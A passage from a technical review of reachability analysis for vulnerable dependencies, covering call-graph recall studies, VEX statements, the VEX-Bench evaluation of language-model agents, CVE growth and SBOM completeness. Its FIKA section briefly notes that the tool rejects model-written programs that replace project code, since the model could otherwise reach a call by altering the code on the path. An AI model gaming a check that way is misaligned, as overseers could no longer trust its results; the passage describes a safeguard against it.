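| Dependency injection | A framework creates objects and hands them to the code that uses them | A web framework that supplies a database connection |
| Native code | Compiled code in another language calls a function or creates an object | A Python package with a library written in C |
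| Code generated at run time | The program creates new classes or functions while it runs | A Java proxy, which intercepts calls to another object |

Analysis tools often support these features only partially. In an example from *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026), a Java program stores the class name `Target` in a variable, creates an object of that class by reflection and calls its `hello` method. The analysis tool OPAL misses the call because it resolves class names used in reflection only when they are constants. Tools can also miss callbacks. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a program stores a small unnamed function in a variable and then calls it. With default settings, the WALA framework finds the code inside that function, but Soot marks it as unreachable.

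Frameworks can also call code that no application calls directly. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) describes a vulnerability in the Python package oauthenticator. The affected class contains only private methods, which another package calls when a program reads a setting that has no value yet. Python code can also run a function without the usual call syntax, for example when it reads `user.name` or enters a `with` block.

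To find out why tools miss calls, Rafieian and colleagues ran Java programs and looked for executed calls that were absent from the tools' static call graphs. They found 1,459 missing calls across three tools, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then searched the tools' source code for the causes. On the same 28 real-world programs, WALA missed 241 calls, OPAL 507 and Soot 606, so the choice of tool can change the result of an audit. The true numbers are higher because the researchers excluded calls from Java's standard library and calls that the Java runtime makes by itself.

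Some of these gaps are bugs and others are deliberate. Soot's maintainers fixed three of the five problems the researchers reported, including missing support for proxies. WALA's maintainers replied that they had left out calls to the code that creates automatic errors as an intentional trade-off.

### How much the tools miss

Researchers usually measure recall by running a program, recording its calls and checking how many appear in the static graph. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* reports a median recall of 88.4% for Java. Support for dynamic features raised it to 93.5% but made the analysis much slower. The main causes of missed code were objects from native code and calls that the Java runtime makes by itself, not reflective calls.

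Figures from other studies range from 49% to 91%. The Java results below come from *Tai-e* (2022), which presents one of the tools compared. Helm and colleagues cite the first Python figure, and *DyPyBench* (2024) reports the second. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite the JavaScript tool's error rate.

| Language | Tool | What the recall refers to | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Tai-e | Executed calls | 91.31% |
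| Java | Qilin | Executed calls | 83.51% |
| Java | Spark | Executed calls | 73.20% |
| Java | Doop | Executed calls | 68.44% |
| Python | PyCG | Calls in hand-made graphs of five projects | 70% |
| Python | PyCG | Executed calls in 39 projects | 49% |
| JavaScript | SōjiTantei | Reachable vulnerable code, judged by hand | 52% |

The 49% for Python is less of a problem than it looks, because most of the missing calls were to built-in types, such as lists. These calls seldom matter when an auditor is looking for a flaw in a package.

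Tests on small programs are a poor guide to results on real ones. PyCG misses no calls in 103 of 112 small test programs (92%), but finds only 70% of the calls in real projects. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports the same score for a newer Python tool, so this benchmark can't show whether that tool does better on real code. Recall also depends on the program. For Jasml, a small Java program, all eight analyses that Helm and colleagues tested found at least 99.5% of the executed methods.

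Measured recall also depends on how it is calculated. According to *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), earlier work found that one JavaScript method's recall was typically above 80%, averaged over call sites (the places in the code that make calls). In the 2022 study, the same method missed 15,060 executed calls with its stricter setting. An average over call sites also doesn't show how much code each missing call cuts off.

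All these figures are estimates, because nobody can run a program in every possible way. Helm and colleagues proved how far a measurement can be from the truth. If r is the measured recall and c is the share of all possible calls that the test runs covered, then

r × c ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − r) × c

If a tool finds 90% of the executed calls and the runs covered 60% of the possible ones, its true recall lies between 54% and 94%. In practice, nobody knows the exact coverage either. Unit tests add another error because they can call internal functions that the application never reaches. A tool that correctly leaves out these calls then appears to have missed them.

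### One missing call can hide many functions

A reachability tool loses a path if it misses any call on it, so the share of calls it finds can differ from the share of its verdicts that are right. If a path has five calls and the tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds the whole path only 59% of the time. Its chance of correctly reporting the function as reachable may be higher, since other paths may lead to it.

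Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested reachability analysis on two Python programs, asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains. They built call graphs with the analysis tool Joern, then ran the programs to see which supposedly unreachable functions were called.

| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Functions without a path | 123 | 24 |
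| Functions without a path that ran anyway | 113 | 19 |

Joern's call graph for asciinema lacked four calls, which made 50 of the program's 113 functions look unreachable. The program stores a class for each of its commands, such as recording or playback, and later creates an object of whichever class the user's command requires. Joern did not follow this step, so it missed the calls. A code scanner had reported security problems in five of the functions that Joern's graph marked as unreachable, and all five were among these 50.

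These error rates do not apply to packages. The researchers chose programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with one made by hand. They also examined the programs' own functions, most of which can run. In asciinema, at least 124 of the 134 can, so almost any "unreachable" result was bound to be wrong. By contrast, most functions in a typical dependency tree probably never run.

A tool can therefore be right about most warnings and still miss many reachable flaws. Suppose an application has 100 warnings and can reach the flawed code in 25 cases, the same share as in the 60 JavaScript projects that researchers examined by hand. With SōjiTantei's error rate, a tool would miss about 12 of the 25, or almost half. If it reported no false paths, it would find no path for 87 warnings and be right about 75 of them, or 86%.

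### Missing or wrong function names

Even with a perfect call graph, reachability analysis gives the wrong answer if it searches for the wrong function. Most advisories don't name the vulnerable functions in machine-readable form, according to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), and *VEX-Bench* (2026) reports that reliable function-level records exist only for Go. Using Go's records, the first study's tool reduced 121 vulnerability reports for 12 projects to 31. The study counts the other 90 as false alarms, which is correct only if the call graphs missed no path to the vulnerable functions.

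For other languages, researchers usually rely on the fixing commit, but many records don't link to one. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, found that only 30,773 of the 404,454 records in the National Vulnerability Database had a patch link to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's site. Many of the others presumably concern closed-source products.

Ouchebara and Dupont also cite audits of three datasets that labelled every function changed by a fixing commit as vulnerable. The audits found that 25%, 52% and 60% of these labels were correct. Keeping a function only if the commit changed no other function, or if the CVE description names it, raises accuracy to 86–92% but discards many vulnerable functions. The datasets consist mainly of C and C++ code, so the rates may differ for npm or PyPI packages.

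*Hidden Amplifiers* tested the method on npm and PyPI. The method recovered function names for 31 of 45 advisories, leaving nearly a third with no function to search for. Its precision was 84%, so about one in six of the recovered names was wrong.

Omitting a flawed function from the record is usually worse than listing an extra one, because the analysis can then wrongly report that a program is safe. For example, if C has a second flawed function, `unpackStream`, but the record lists only `unpack`, the analysis can miss a program that calls `unpackStream`.

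### What the internal resolution rate leaves out

An auditor rarely has a list of real calls to compare with a graph. *Hidden Amplifiers* therefore proposes a measure that needs only the package's code:

internal resolution rate = resolved internal call sites ÷ all internal call sites

A call site is a place in the code that makes a call. It is internal if the call stays within the package and is not dynamic, and resolved if the tool has found the function it calls. In 70% of the 50 npm and PyPI packages studied, the tool resolved at least 85% of internal call sites, which the study considers high enough for reachability analysis. In 20% of the packages, it resolved less than 60%.

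The rate excludes the calls that matter most for function-level auditing. Suppose package B has 100 call sites, of which 40 are internal, 30 call other packages and 30 are dynamic. A tool that resolves 38 of the 40 internal ones gets a rate of 0.95, even if it resolves none of the other 60. Its graph might contain no calls from B to C. The rate also doesn't show whether the tool has linked a call to the wrong function, and it leaves out functions that run when a program reads a value.

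A low rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a graph, but a high rate does little to show that the graph is reliable. The study attributes the low rates to dynamic calls, but its formula excludes such calls, so it is unclear which calls it counted. The sample consisted of popular packages, which may be better maintained than most.

### Running the code instead

Running a call proves that it can happen. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) describes a tool that has a language model write code to run library calls. FIKA first uses class hierarchy analysis (CHA) to find every library call in a Java project's own code that public methods can reach. It then runs the project's tests to see which of these calls they execute.

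For each remaining call site, FIKA gives the model DeepSeek V3.2 a short path from a public method to the call, along with the code on that path. The model writes a small program that should follow the path. FIKA runs the program, checks whether it reached the call site, and returns any error to the model for another try, for up to five rounds in total. FIKA rejects programs that replace parts of the project, because the model could otherwise reach the call by changing the code along the path.

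| Call sites in eight projects | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable according to static analysis | 3,219 | 100% |
| Executed by existing tests | 1,754 | 54% |
| Newly executed by FIKA | 609 | 19% |
| Never executed | 856 | 27% |

The model reached 609 (42%) of the 1,465 call sites that the tests had missed. Existing tests had the lowest coverage in PDFBox, a PDF library, where they executed only 18% of the call sites. Many of its library calls write log messages about rare errors. FIKA reached another 223, for example by supplying a damaged file. Most of the 609 paths had only one or two steps, so the study provides little evidence about longer paths.

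Gamage and colleagues also compared FIKA's static analysis with Semgrep, a code scanner, on 13 modules with known vulnerabilities.

| Semgrep's result | CVEs | CVEs with a path in FIKA's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, because the code matches a pattern | 16 | 15 |
| Reachable, because the package is present | 26 | 12 |
| Undetermined | 135 | 31 |

This comparison somewhat favors FIKA because, where Semgrep had no pattern for the flawed function, FIKA counted a path to any function in the vulnerable package. For 43 of the 58 CVEs with a path, the result therefore shows only that the project can call some function in the package.

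Existing tests already executed the relevant call for 14 of the 58 CVEs. For the other 44, the researchers compared FIKA with Jazzer, a fuzzer that runs a program with many automatically varied inputs. FIKA succeeded in 43 cases. Jazzer succeeded in 36 when it had the same amount of time, which was sometimes very short, such as 17 seconds for two of the CVEs. Jazzer's total rose to 38 when it had 15 minutes for each case it had missed.

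FIKA also doesn't follow calls from one library to another. For the restore application, it could show that `restoreBackup` calls `A.importBackup`, but not that `C.unpack` runs. Its programs may start from public methods that the finished application never uses.

Even with these limits, a success shows that a call can run, but a failure doesn't rule the call out, because the next input might trigger it. In the asciinema experiment, the project's own integration script ran 86 of the 123 functions that had no path, and another 27 ran when the researchers added scenarios such as uploads and errors. FIKA sometimes failed because the model could not create the complicated objects that a method needed, even though a real application might create them routinely.

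### What a "not reachable" verdict is worth

Tools differ in how they report finding no path. *CAPE* treats the vulnerable component as not exploitable, a conclusion that a call graph cannot support. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes an automated system for finding vulnerabilities, uses the label "Unlikely" instead. According to DeepSource's *Reachability analysis for Java* (2026), the company's scanner marks a vulnerability as unknown if it could not fully analyse the project.

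Deciding when to give the verdict "unknown" is difficult. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule based on properties of the function itself, such as whether its name marks it as private. The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown", but none of the five that concerned security problems. The missing calls were often several steps earlier on the path, which the rule did not cover.

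A more promising approach is to print a warning where the analysis fails. Rafieian and colleagues added such warnings to the three Java tools. The warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs that had not been used to create them. Developers can also act on the warnings. A coding agent given the researchers' reports rewrote 30 of 47 problematic pieces of code so that the tools could analyze them.

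How far developers should trust the verdict depends on the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | What the verdict is worth |
|---|---|
| No path in a Go or Java graph, reviewed function names, and no sign of unsupported features | Good enough to postpone an update, but not to cancel it |
| No path in a Python or JavaScript graph | A reason to deal with other warnings first |
| No path to a function that a program identified from a fixing commit | Little, until someone has checked the name |
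| A high internal resolution rate | Almost nothing extra, because the rate excludes calls between packages |
| Tests that never ran the function | Little, unless they cover the application's real uses of the package |
| A model or fuzzer that failed to run the function | Almost nothing |

Combining static analysis with tests makes the verdict more reliable, because the two tend to miss different calls. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite two evaluations of Eclipse Steady, which uses both. In 7.9% and 11.7% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code, only the combination revealed it. Both methods can still miss the same call, such as a reflective call after a rare error.

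## Whether a reachable vulnerability can be exploited

Even a correct "reachable" verdict doesn't show that anyone can use the flaw. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker can actually trigger it in a particular application and configuration. A package-level warning therefore leaves an analyst with four claims to check:

1. The vulnerable package is in the application.
2. The vulnerable function is in that copy of the package.
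3. The application can reach the function.
4. An attacker can trigger the flaw.

### Where each claim can fail

A product can contain a vulnerable package without the vulnerable function. *VEX Use Cases* (2022), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a company that was safe from Log4Shell because it had removed the class with the vulnerable code before shipping its product. An SCA tool could still print a warning about the package.

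The function can also be present but unreachable. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory. According to CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were not vulnerable, because the random number function never calls the flawed code.

A reachable function may still be safe because of the application's configuration or environment. *VEX-Bench*, which tests how well coding agents judge exploitability, includes a flaw that affects the workflow tool Apache Airflow only if someone changes a setting to turn on a feature that is off by default. In another case, the flaw needs a runtime environment that supported deployments of the database query engine Presto don't provide.

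Finally, an attacker may have no control over the input. This might protect the export application even if `C.pack` called `C.unpack` to check each finished archive. But if users can name the files in an archive, an attacker might choose a name such as `../../settings` and make the check overwrite a file elsewhere on the server. An analyst therefore has to trace where the data comes from as well as which functions run.

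### How VEX records the answer

Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for publishing the result of such an analysis, so that every customer does not have to repeat it. A statement gives a product version one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A statement for the export application might contain:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": {"name": "CVE-2026-12345"},
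  "products": [{"@id": "pkg:generic/export-app@1.4.0"}],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "impact_statement": "The application never unpacks archives."
}
```

The fields follow a template that FINOS, a foundation for open-source financial software, gives the maintainers of one of its projects. The justification is one of five codes, which correspond closely to the four claims.

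| Justification for "not affected" | Claim that fails | Example from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The package is present | A product without any Java code cannot contain Log4j |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The function is present | The compiler removed the function |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The function is reachable | The product includes an old library but never uses it |
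| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | An attacker can trigger the flaw | The function runs only after a hardware fault |
| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | An attacker can trigger the flaw | Earlier code removes dangerous input |

CISA has moved its description of the codes to an archive of possibly outdated material, but suppliers such as Docker still use the codes. The documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, advises analysts to try the justifications in order, because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. An analyst can check a lockfile for a package in seconds, but proving that no attacker can influence an input may require reading much of the application.

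Airflow's setting fits none of the codes well. CISA allows the last code only for protections that users cannot configure or disable, and an Airflow user can change the setting. If a supplier publishes "not affected" because of a default setting, a customer who changes that setting can unknowingly make the statement false.

The fourth code also has a gap because it applies when an attacker could not trigger the flaw without first exploiting another vulnerability. CISA's guide explicitly excludes attacks that chain several vulnerabilities, so a flaw that is harmless today can become dangerous when someone finds the other vulnerability. Suppliers also disagree about how skilled an attacker to assume. Alrich (2023), a member of the group that developed VEX, contrasts the Mayo Clinic with a local dry cleaner, which a hostile government is less likely to target. Alrich argues that the justification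 lets each customer judge whether the supplier's reasoning is good enough for the customer's own situation.

### Who issues statements, and what a wrong one costs

Suppliers, which can be companies, open-source maintainers or Linux distributions, issue most of the statements that customers treat as authoritative. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) also lists researchers, vulnerability coordinators, scanning tools and regulators as possible authors. A digital signature can show who wrote a statement, but not whether it is true. CISA also warns that software without a statement may still be at risk, since many open-source maintainers have no time to write any.

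A statement about a package does not automatically apply to an application that uses it. B's maintainers would have to call B affected, because `B.readArchive` leads to C's flawed function, but the export application is not affected. CISA makes an exception for the first two codes, which a customer may sometimes carry over from a component to the finished product. Even then, another part of the product may reintroduce the vulnerable code, for example by including a copy of the component.

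If a supplier wrongly declares a product affected, customers waste time on an upgrade or workaround, but a wrong "not affected" can hide the danger from all of them. DefectDojo, a tool that collects the findings of security scanners, marks a warning as a false positive if a VEX statement declares the vulnerable code unreachable. If a "not affected" statement has no justification, DefectDojo still removes the warning from the list of problems to fix, but notes the omission in the description.

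### How VEX-Bench tests agents

Writing these statements takes a lot of expert time, about 30 minutes per case in *VEX-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents could do the work instead. Each of its 75 cases pairs an open-source project with a known CVE in one of the project's dependencies. The cases cover 67 CVEs and 35 projects, with 30 cases in Go, 25 in Java and 20 in Python.

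The researchers started from the 100 most-starred GitHub repositories with permissive licences. They looked for pull requests that mentioned a CVE and changed a manifest or lockfile, then had five people with security experience label the cases by hand. The project was truly affected in only 22 of the 75 cases (29.3%). In 38 cases the vulnerable code was unreachable, and in the other 15 it was absent or needed a configuration or environment that the project did not have.

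An agent receives the project's source code and the CVE number. It has to look up the vulnerability online, find out how the project uses the package, and choose a verdict within ten minutes. The median project has about 273,000 lines of code, so the agent can't read all of it. The researchers tested nine models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and ran each combination three times.

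They scored the status, affected or not, with precision, here the share of flagged projects that were truly affected, and recall, the share of affected projects that the agent flagged. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The researchers also scored the agent's reason, using five categories: affected, absent, unreachable, needs a configuration and needs an environment. They calculated F1 for each category and averaged the five results to get the macro-F1. A rare category counts as much as a common one, so a mistake on one of the few environment cases lowers the macro-F1 far more than a mistake on one of the 38 unreachable ones.

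| Model | Status F1 | Reason macro-F1 | Affected projects missed (of 22) | False alarms (of 53) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 3 | 6 | $0.595 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 73.5% | 6 | 2 | $1.082 |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.5% | 61.7% | 7 | 4 | $0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8% | 56.1% | 5 | 8 | $0.281 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2% | 60.3% | 7 | 5 | $0.075 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.6% | 7 | 5 | $0.222 |
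| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.1% | 60.4% | 10 | 3 | $0.274 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.7% | 44.8% | 10 | 4 | $0.037 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.3% | 47.2% | 13 | 5 | $0.027 |

The counts of missed projects and false alarms are calculated from each model's average precision and recall, then rounded to whole cases. Misses include cases where the agent ran out of time or gave no valid answer, which happened most often with MiniMax-M2.7.

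GPT-5.5 found 16 of the 22 affected projects and missed six, a recall of 72.7%. Its overall accuracy of 89.3% makes these misses easy to overlook, because most projects were not affected. A program that always answered "not affected" would be right 70.7% of the time but would find none of the affected projects. MiniMax-M2.7 was only slightly more accurate than that, at 71.1%.

Only GPT-5.5 scored above 70% for its reasons, and some of its mistakes were arguable. It often answered that a flaw needed a particular configuration when the official label was "unreachable". The researchers reviewed five such cases and found both explanations valid in four, because the default settings left the vulnerable component switched off. Opus 4.6 more often mistook unreachable flaws for real ones.

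### Ordinary scanners on the same cases

The researchers also ran two package-level scanners. One of them, OSV-Scanner, flagged 17 of the 22 affected projects, one more than GPT-5.5. But it also raised 45 false alarms, which made it almost useless for telling affected projects from unaffected ones. Judging by the published percentages, all five of its misses were in projects it failed to analyse.

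Function-level analysis helped less than one might expect. On the 30 Go cases, OSV-Scanner's reachability mode cut false alarms from 22 to 15 but missed one of the seven affected projects. Govulncheck found only two of the seven, mostly because it has to build a project before analysing it and could build only 19 of the 30. Those 19 included three affected projects, so it missed only one that it could analyse.

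The annotators had labelled the vulnerability unreachable in 70% of the tools' false alarms, even though the tools had found a path to it. Configuration and environment were therefore not the main causes. The researchers blame imprecise call graphs and paths that depend on conditions the program never meets.

### Missed flaws and needless upgrades

Whether an agent is good enough depends on how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to upgrade a package needlessly. A team that upgraded all 75 projects would miss no flaws but make 53 needless upgrades. With Opus 4.6, it would make six needless upgrades and miss an average of 2.7 flaws. Upgrading everything therefore adds 47 needless upgrades and catches 2.7 more flaws, or about 18 needless upgrades per extra flaw caught. If missing a flaw is more than 18 times as bad as a needless upgrade, upgrading everything is the better choice.

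Of the two best models, Opus 4.6 would cause four more needless upgrades than GPT-5.5 but catch 3.3 more flaws. That makes it the better choice if a missed flaw is even slightly worse than a needless upgrade, as it usually is. It also costs about half as much to run.

The agent's price hardly matters here, since GPT-5.5 could assess all 75 cases for about $81 and Opus 4.6 for about $45, while a person working at the annotators' pace would need more than 37 hours. But an upgrade can also take little work. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes discussed there needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

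This suggests saving the analysis for flaws whose fix takes more than a lockfile update, such as a move to a new major version. A team can then start with the flaws the agent flags as exploitable and return to the rest later, instead of treating a "not affected" result as final.

### How far to trust the benchmark

With only 22 affected projects, a few cases can change the ranking. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's recall runs from about 52% to 87%, and Opus 4.6's lead in recall is three or four projects. GPT-5.5's recall also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, or two projects.

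Some of the labels may be wrong, so an agent that disagrees with one is not always mistaken. Experts evidently find some of these cases hard. When all five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.667, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed their differences and agreed on common rules. A second annotator reviewed each later label and confirmed 88.3% without changes.

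The projects are also among the most popular on GitHub, and in every case someone had already proposed a dependency change that mentioned the CVE. The 29.3% is therefore not the share of all scanner warnings that matter. The benchmark excludes JavaScript, and its labels are based only on source code and default settings, so a flaw labelled "not affected" could be exploitable on a server with different settings.

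However, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so current agents may well miss fewer flaws.

Agents could also attack a test copy of the application, which would provide better evidence than a verdict. A successful attack would prove that the flaw is exploitable, though a failed one would prove little. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack that runs unauthorised code, and suggests using this ability to decide which patches are urgent.

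### More vulnerabilities to assess

The number of vulnerabilities to assess roughly doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). In June, an international association of security teams had predicted only about 66,000 for the whole year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

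AI is probably a large part of the reason, but nobody knows how large. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, but far fewer CVEs formally credit it. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck found 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, but such counts miss anyone who used AI without mentioning it. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* notes that the growth in CVEs had already accelerated in October 2022. On GitHub, vulnerability reports quadrupled in early 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026).

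Attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. But the total number of exploited vulnerabilities is still rising. Google's researchers counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Attackers have also become faster. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

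The people who supply vulnerability data are struggling to keep up. In April, the US standards institute NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database and now concentrates on the most dangerous ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This lets more people help with a fix, but attackers can read the report before the flaw is fixed.

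VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in important software. By early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in open-source projects but marked only 217 as fixed. curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of it rests on a misreading.

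CVE totals cover all kinds of software, including routers and commercial products, so warnings about a project's dependencies have not necessarily doubled too. Among 1,000 warnings like those in VEX-Bench, about 293 would be real, and an agent with GPT-5.5's recall would miss about 80 of them. If the warnings doubled to 2,000, the agent would miss about 160.

CISA has responded with a simpler way of setting priorities. Since June, its directive BOD 26-04 has required US federal agencies to consider whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. The four criteria do not include whether the application calls the vulnerable function.

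## Recording and ranking dependencies by function

Customers who buy the restore application usually can't trace its calls because they don't have the source code. The supplier can publish a VEX statement, but it covers only one vulnerability, and someone may find another flaw in package C next month. To let customers check new advisories themselves, the supplier would have to record which functions the application uses, not only which packages it contains.

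### What a function-level record contains

An ordinary SBOM for the restore application, cut down to the essentials, might look like this in the CycloneDX format:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "metadata": {
    "component": { "bom-ref": "app", "name": "restore-app", "version": "1.4.0" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "bom-ref": "a", "name": "package-a", "version": "2.1.0" },
    { "bom-ref": "b", "name": "package-b", "version": "1.4.2" },
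    { "bom-ref": "c", "name": "package-c", "version": "3.2.5" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "app", "dependsOn": ["a"] },
    { "ref": "a", "dependsOn": ["b"] },
    { "ref": "b", "dependsOn": ["c"] }
  ]
}
```

A reader can see that the application contains C 3.2.5 and that C came in through B. But the export application's SBOM would be the same apart from the application's name. A record that tells them apart needs more fields. This layout is an illustration, not an existing standard:

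```json
{
  "functions_used": {
    "package-a@2.1.0": ["importBackup"],
    "package-b@1.4.2": ["readArchive"],
    "package-c@3.2.5": ["unpack"]
  },
  "calls": [
    {
      "from": "package-b@1.4.2#readArchive",
      "to": "package-c@3.2.5#unpack",
      "call_site": "archive.js:48",
      "method": "static analysis",
      "confidence": "high"
    }
  ],
  "not_analysed": ["functions called by a computed name"]
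}
```

A customer can check a new advisory against the list of functions in seconds if the advisory names the flawed function. The calls (only one appears here) show how the application reaches that function, so the customer can verify the supplier's claim. The method field shows whether a tool inferred a call from the code or recorded it while the application ran. The confidence field marks uncertain links, such as a call that could go to several functions.

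The last field is easy to forget. If `unpackStream` is missing from the list, either the application doesn't use it or the tool didn't detect the call, and the customer needs to know whether the tool could have missed it.

### How complete existing SBOMs are

Most published SBOMs lack even reliable links between packages. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) examined 78,612 SBOM files from public code repositories, of which 77,092 were readable. At least 36,551 of the files came from one automated system that ran SBOM tools on public repositories in 2022, so the study also gives results without them.

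| Links between components | All readable SBOMs | Without the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| No dependency section | 52.9% | 42.3% |
| Section present, but more than half of the components have no link | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| At least half of the components have a link | 38.3% | 46.3% |

Some of these SBOMs listed only one component, so they had nothing to link. Among those with at least two components, 48.1% still had no dependency section.

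Whether an SBOM includes the dependency section depends on the tool that wrote it, and the format makes almost no difference. A CycloneDX tool for Go always included the section, while Syft, a popular general-purpose tool, left it out of 58.1% of its files. Microsoft's tool nearly always included it but linked every package directly to the application, so its SBOM for the restore application would count as well connected without showing that C came in through B.

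A program makes a dangerous mistake if it treats a missing link as proof that the application can't reach a package. In the SBOMs with too few links, this rule would discard a median of 96.4% of the components. In 1,901 files, the discarded components had at least one of 29 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Zięba-Kozarzewski also tried the rule in a real system for ranking vulnerabilities, where it hid five of 14 known-exploited vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell. All five were in one deliberately vulnerable test application, so the test shows how the error happens but not how often.

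CycloneDX lets a supplier declare that a list of links is incomplete, which would prevent the mistake, but only 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files (0.10%) contained any statement about completeness. An optional `not_analysed` field in a function-level record could easily be used just as rarely.

GitHub's own SBOMs seem to record dependency links much more reliably. Bhuiyan and colleagues generated one for each of 10,000 popular repositories and found dependency links for every listed component. This does not conflict with the earlier study, which covered SBOMs that developers had saved in their repositories. Of the 17 files in that study that GitHub's service had generated, 16 had links.

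None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs met the US minimum requirements, because they did not name the suppliers. GitHub also lists transitive dependencies only if the package that needs them has a version, which is a more serious gap for this purpose. If a project declares A without an exact version and has no lockfile, B and C can be missing from the SBOM, and the links between the remaining components will still look complete.

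### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". An SBOM that lists only A would seem to meet that minimum, even though the flaw is in C.

The Act also bars manufacturers from selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and requires them to handle vulnerabilities in its components throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that knows only about A can hardly meet these duties. Because the ban covers only exploitable vulnerabilities, manufacturers also have a reason to keep function-level records, which could help show that a flaw in C does not affect the product. The Act does not require such records,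 but it allows the European Commission to specify the format and contents of SBOMs later.

Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, so customers may never see it. Manufacturers must give it to the authorities on a reasoned request, if it is needed to check compliance.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026). Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first deadline of 24 hours. This also applies to products on the market before the Act. A manufacturer without a full list of components may struggle to identify within a day which of its products contain C.

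*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, draws on a late-2025 survey of organisations. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* reports that 78% had begun to introduce SBOMs, but 44% were still in a pilot or limited phase.

### CovSBOM

*CovSBOM*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a tool that adds call chains to an existing SBOM for a Java application. The tool downloads the source code of every package in the dependency tree and finds the library functions that the application calls. It then follows the calls inside those functions across packages until none remain. For each function, the tool records the package and version, the line that calls it, the lines that contain its code, and the calls it makes.

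The researchers tested CovSBOM on 23 open-source Java projects with 1,614 dependencies. Four ordinary scanners had produced 145 vulnerability warnings for these projects. The researchers looked up the flawed functions by hand, then used CovSBOM to check whether the recorded calls reached them.

| Result | Warnings |
|---|---|
| No call to the flawed code, so judged false | 105 |
| Call to the flawed code found | 13 |
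| Flawed code could not be located, so the warning stays | 21 |
| Flaw in JavaScript code, which CovSBOM can't analyse | 6 |

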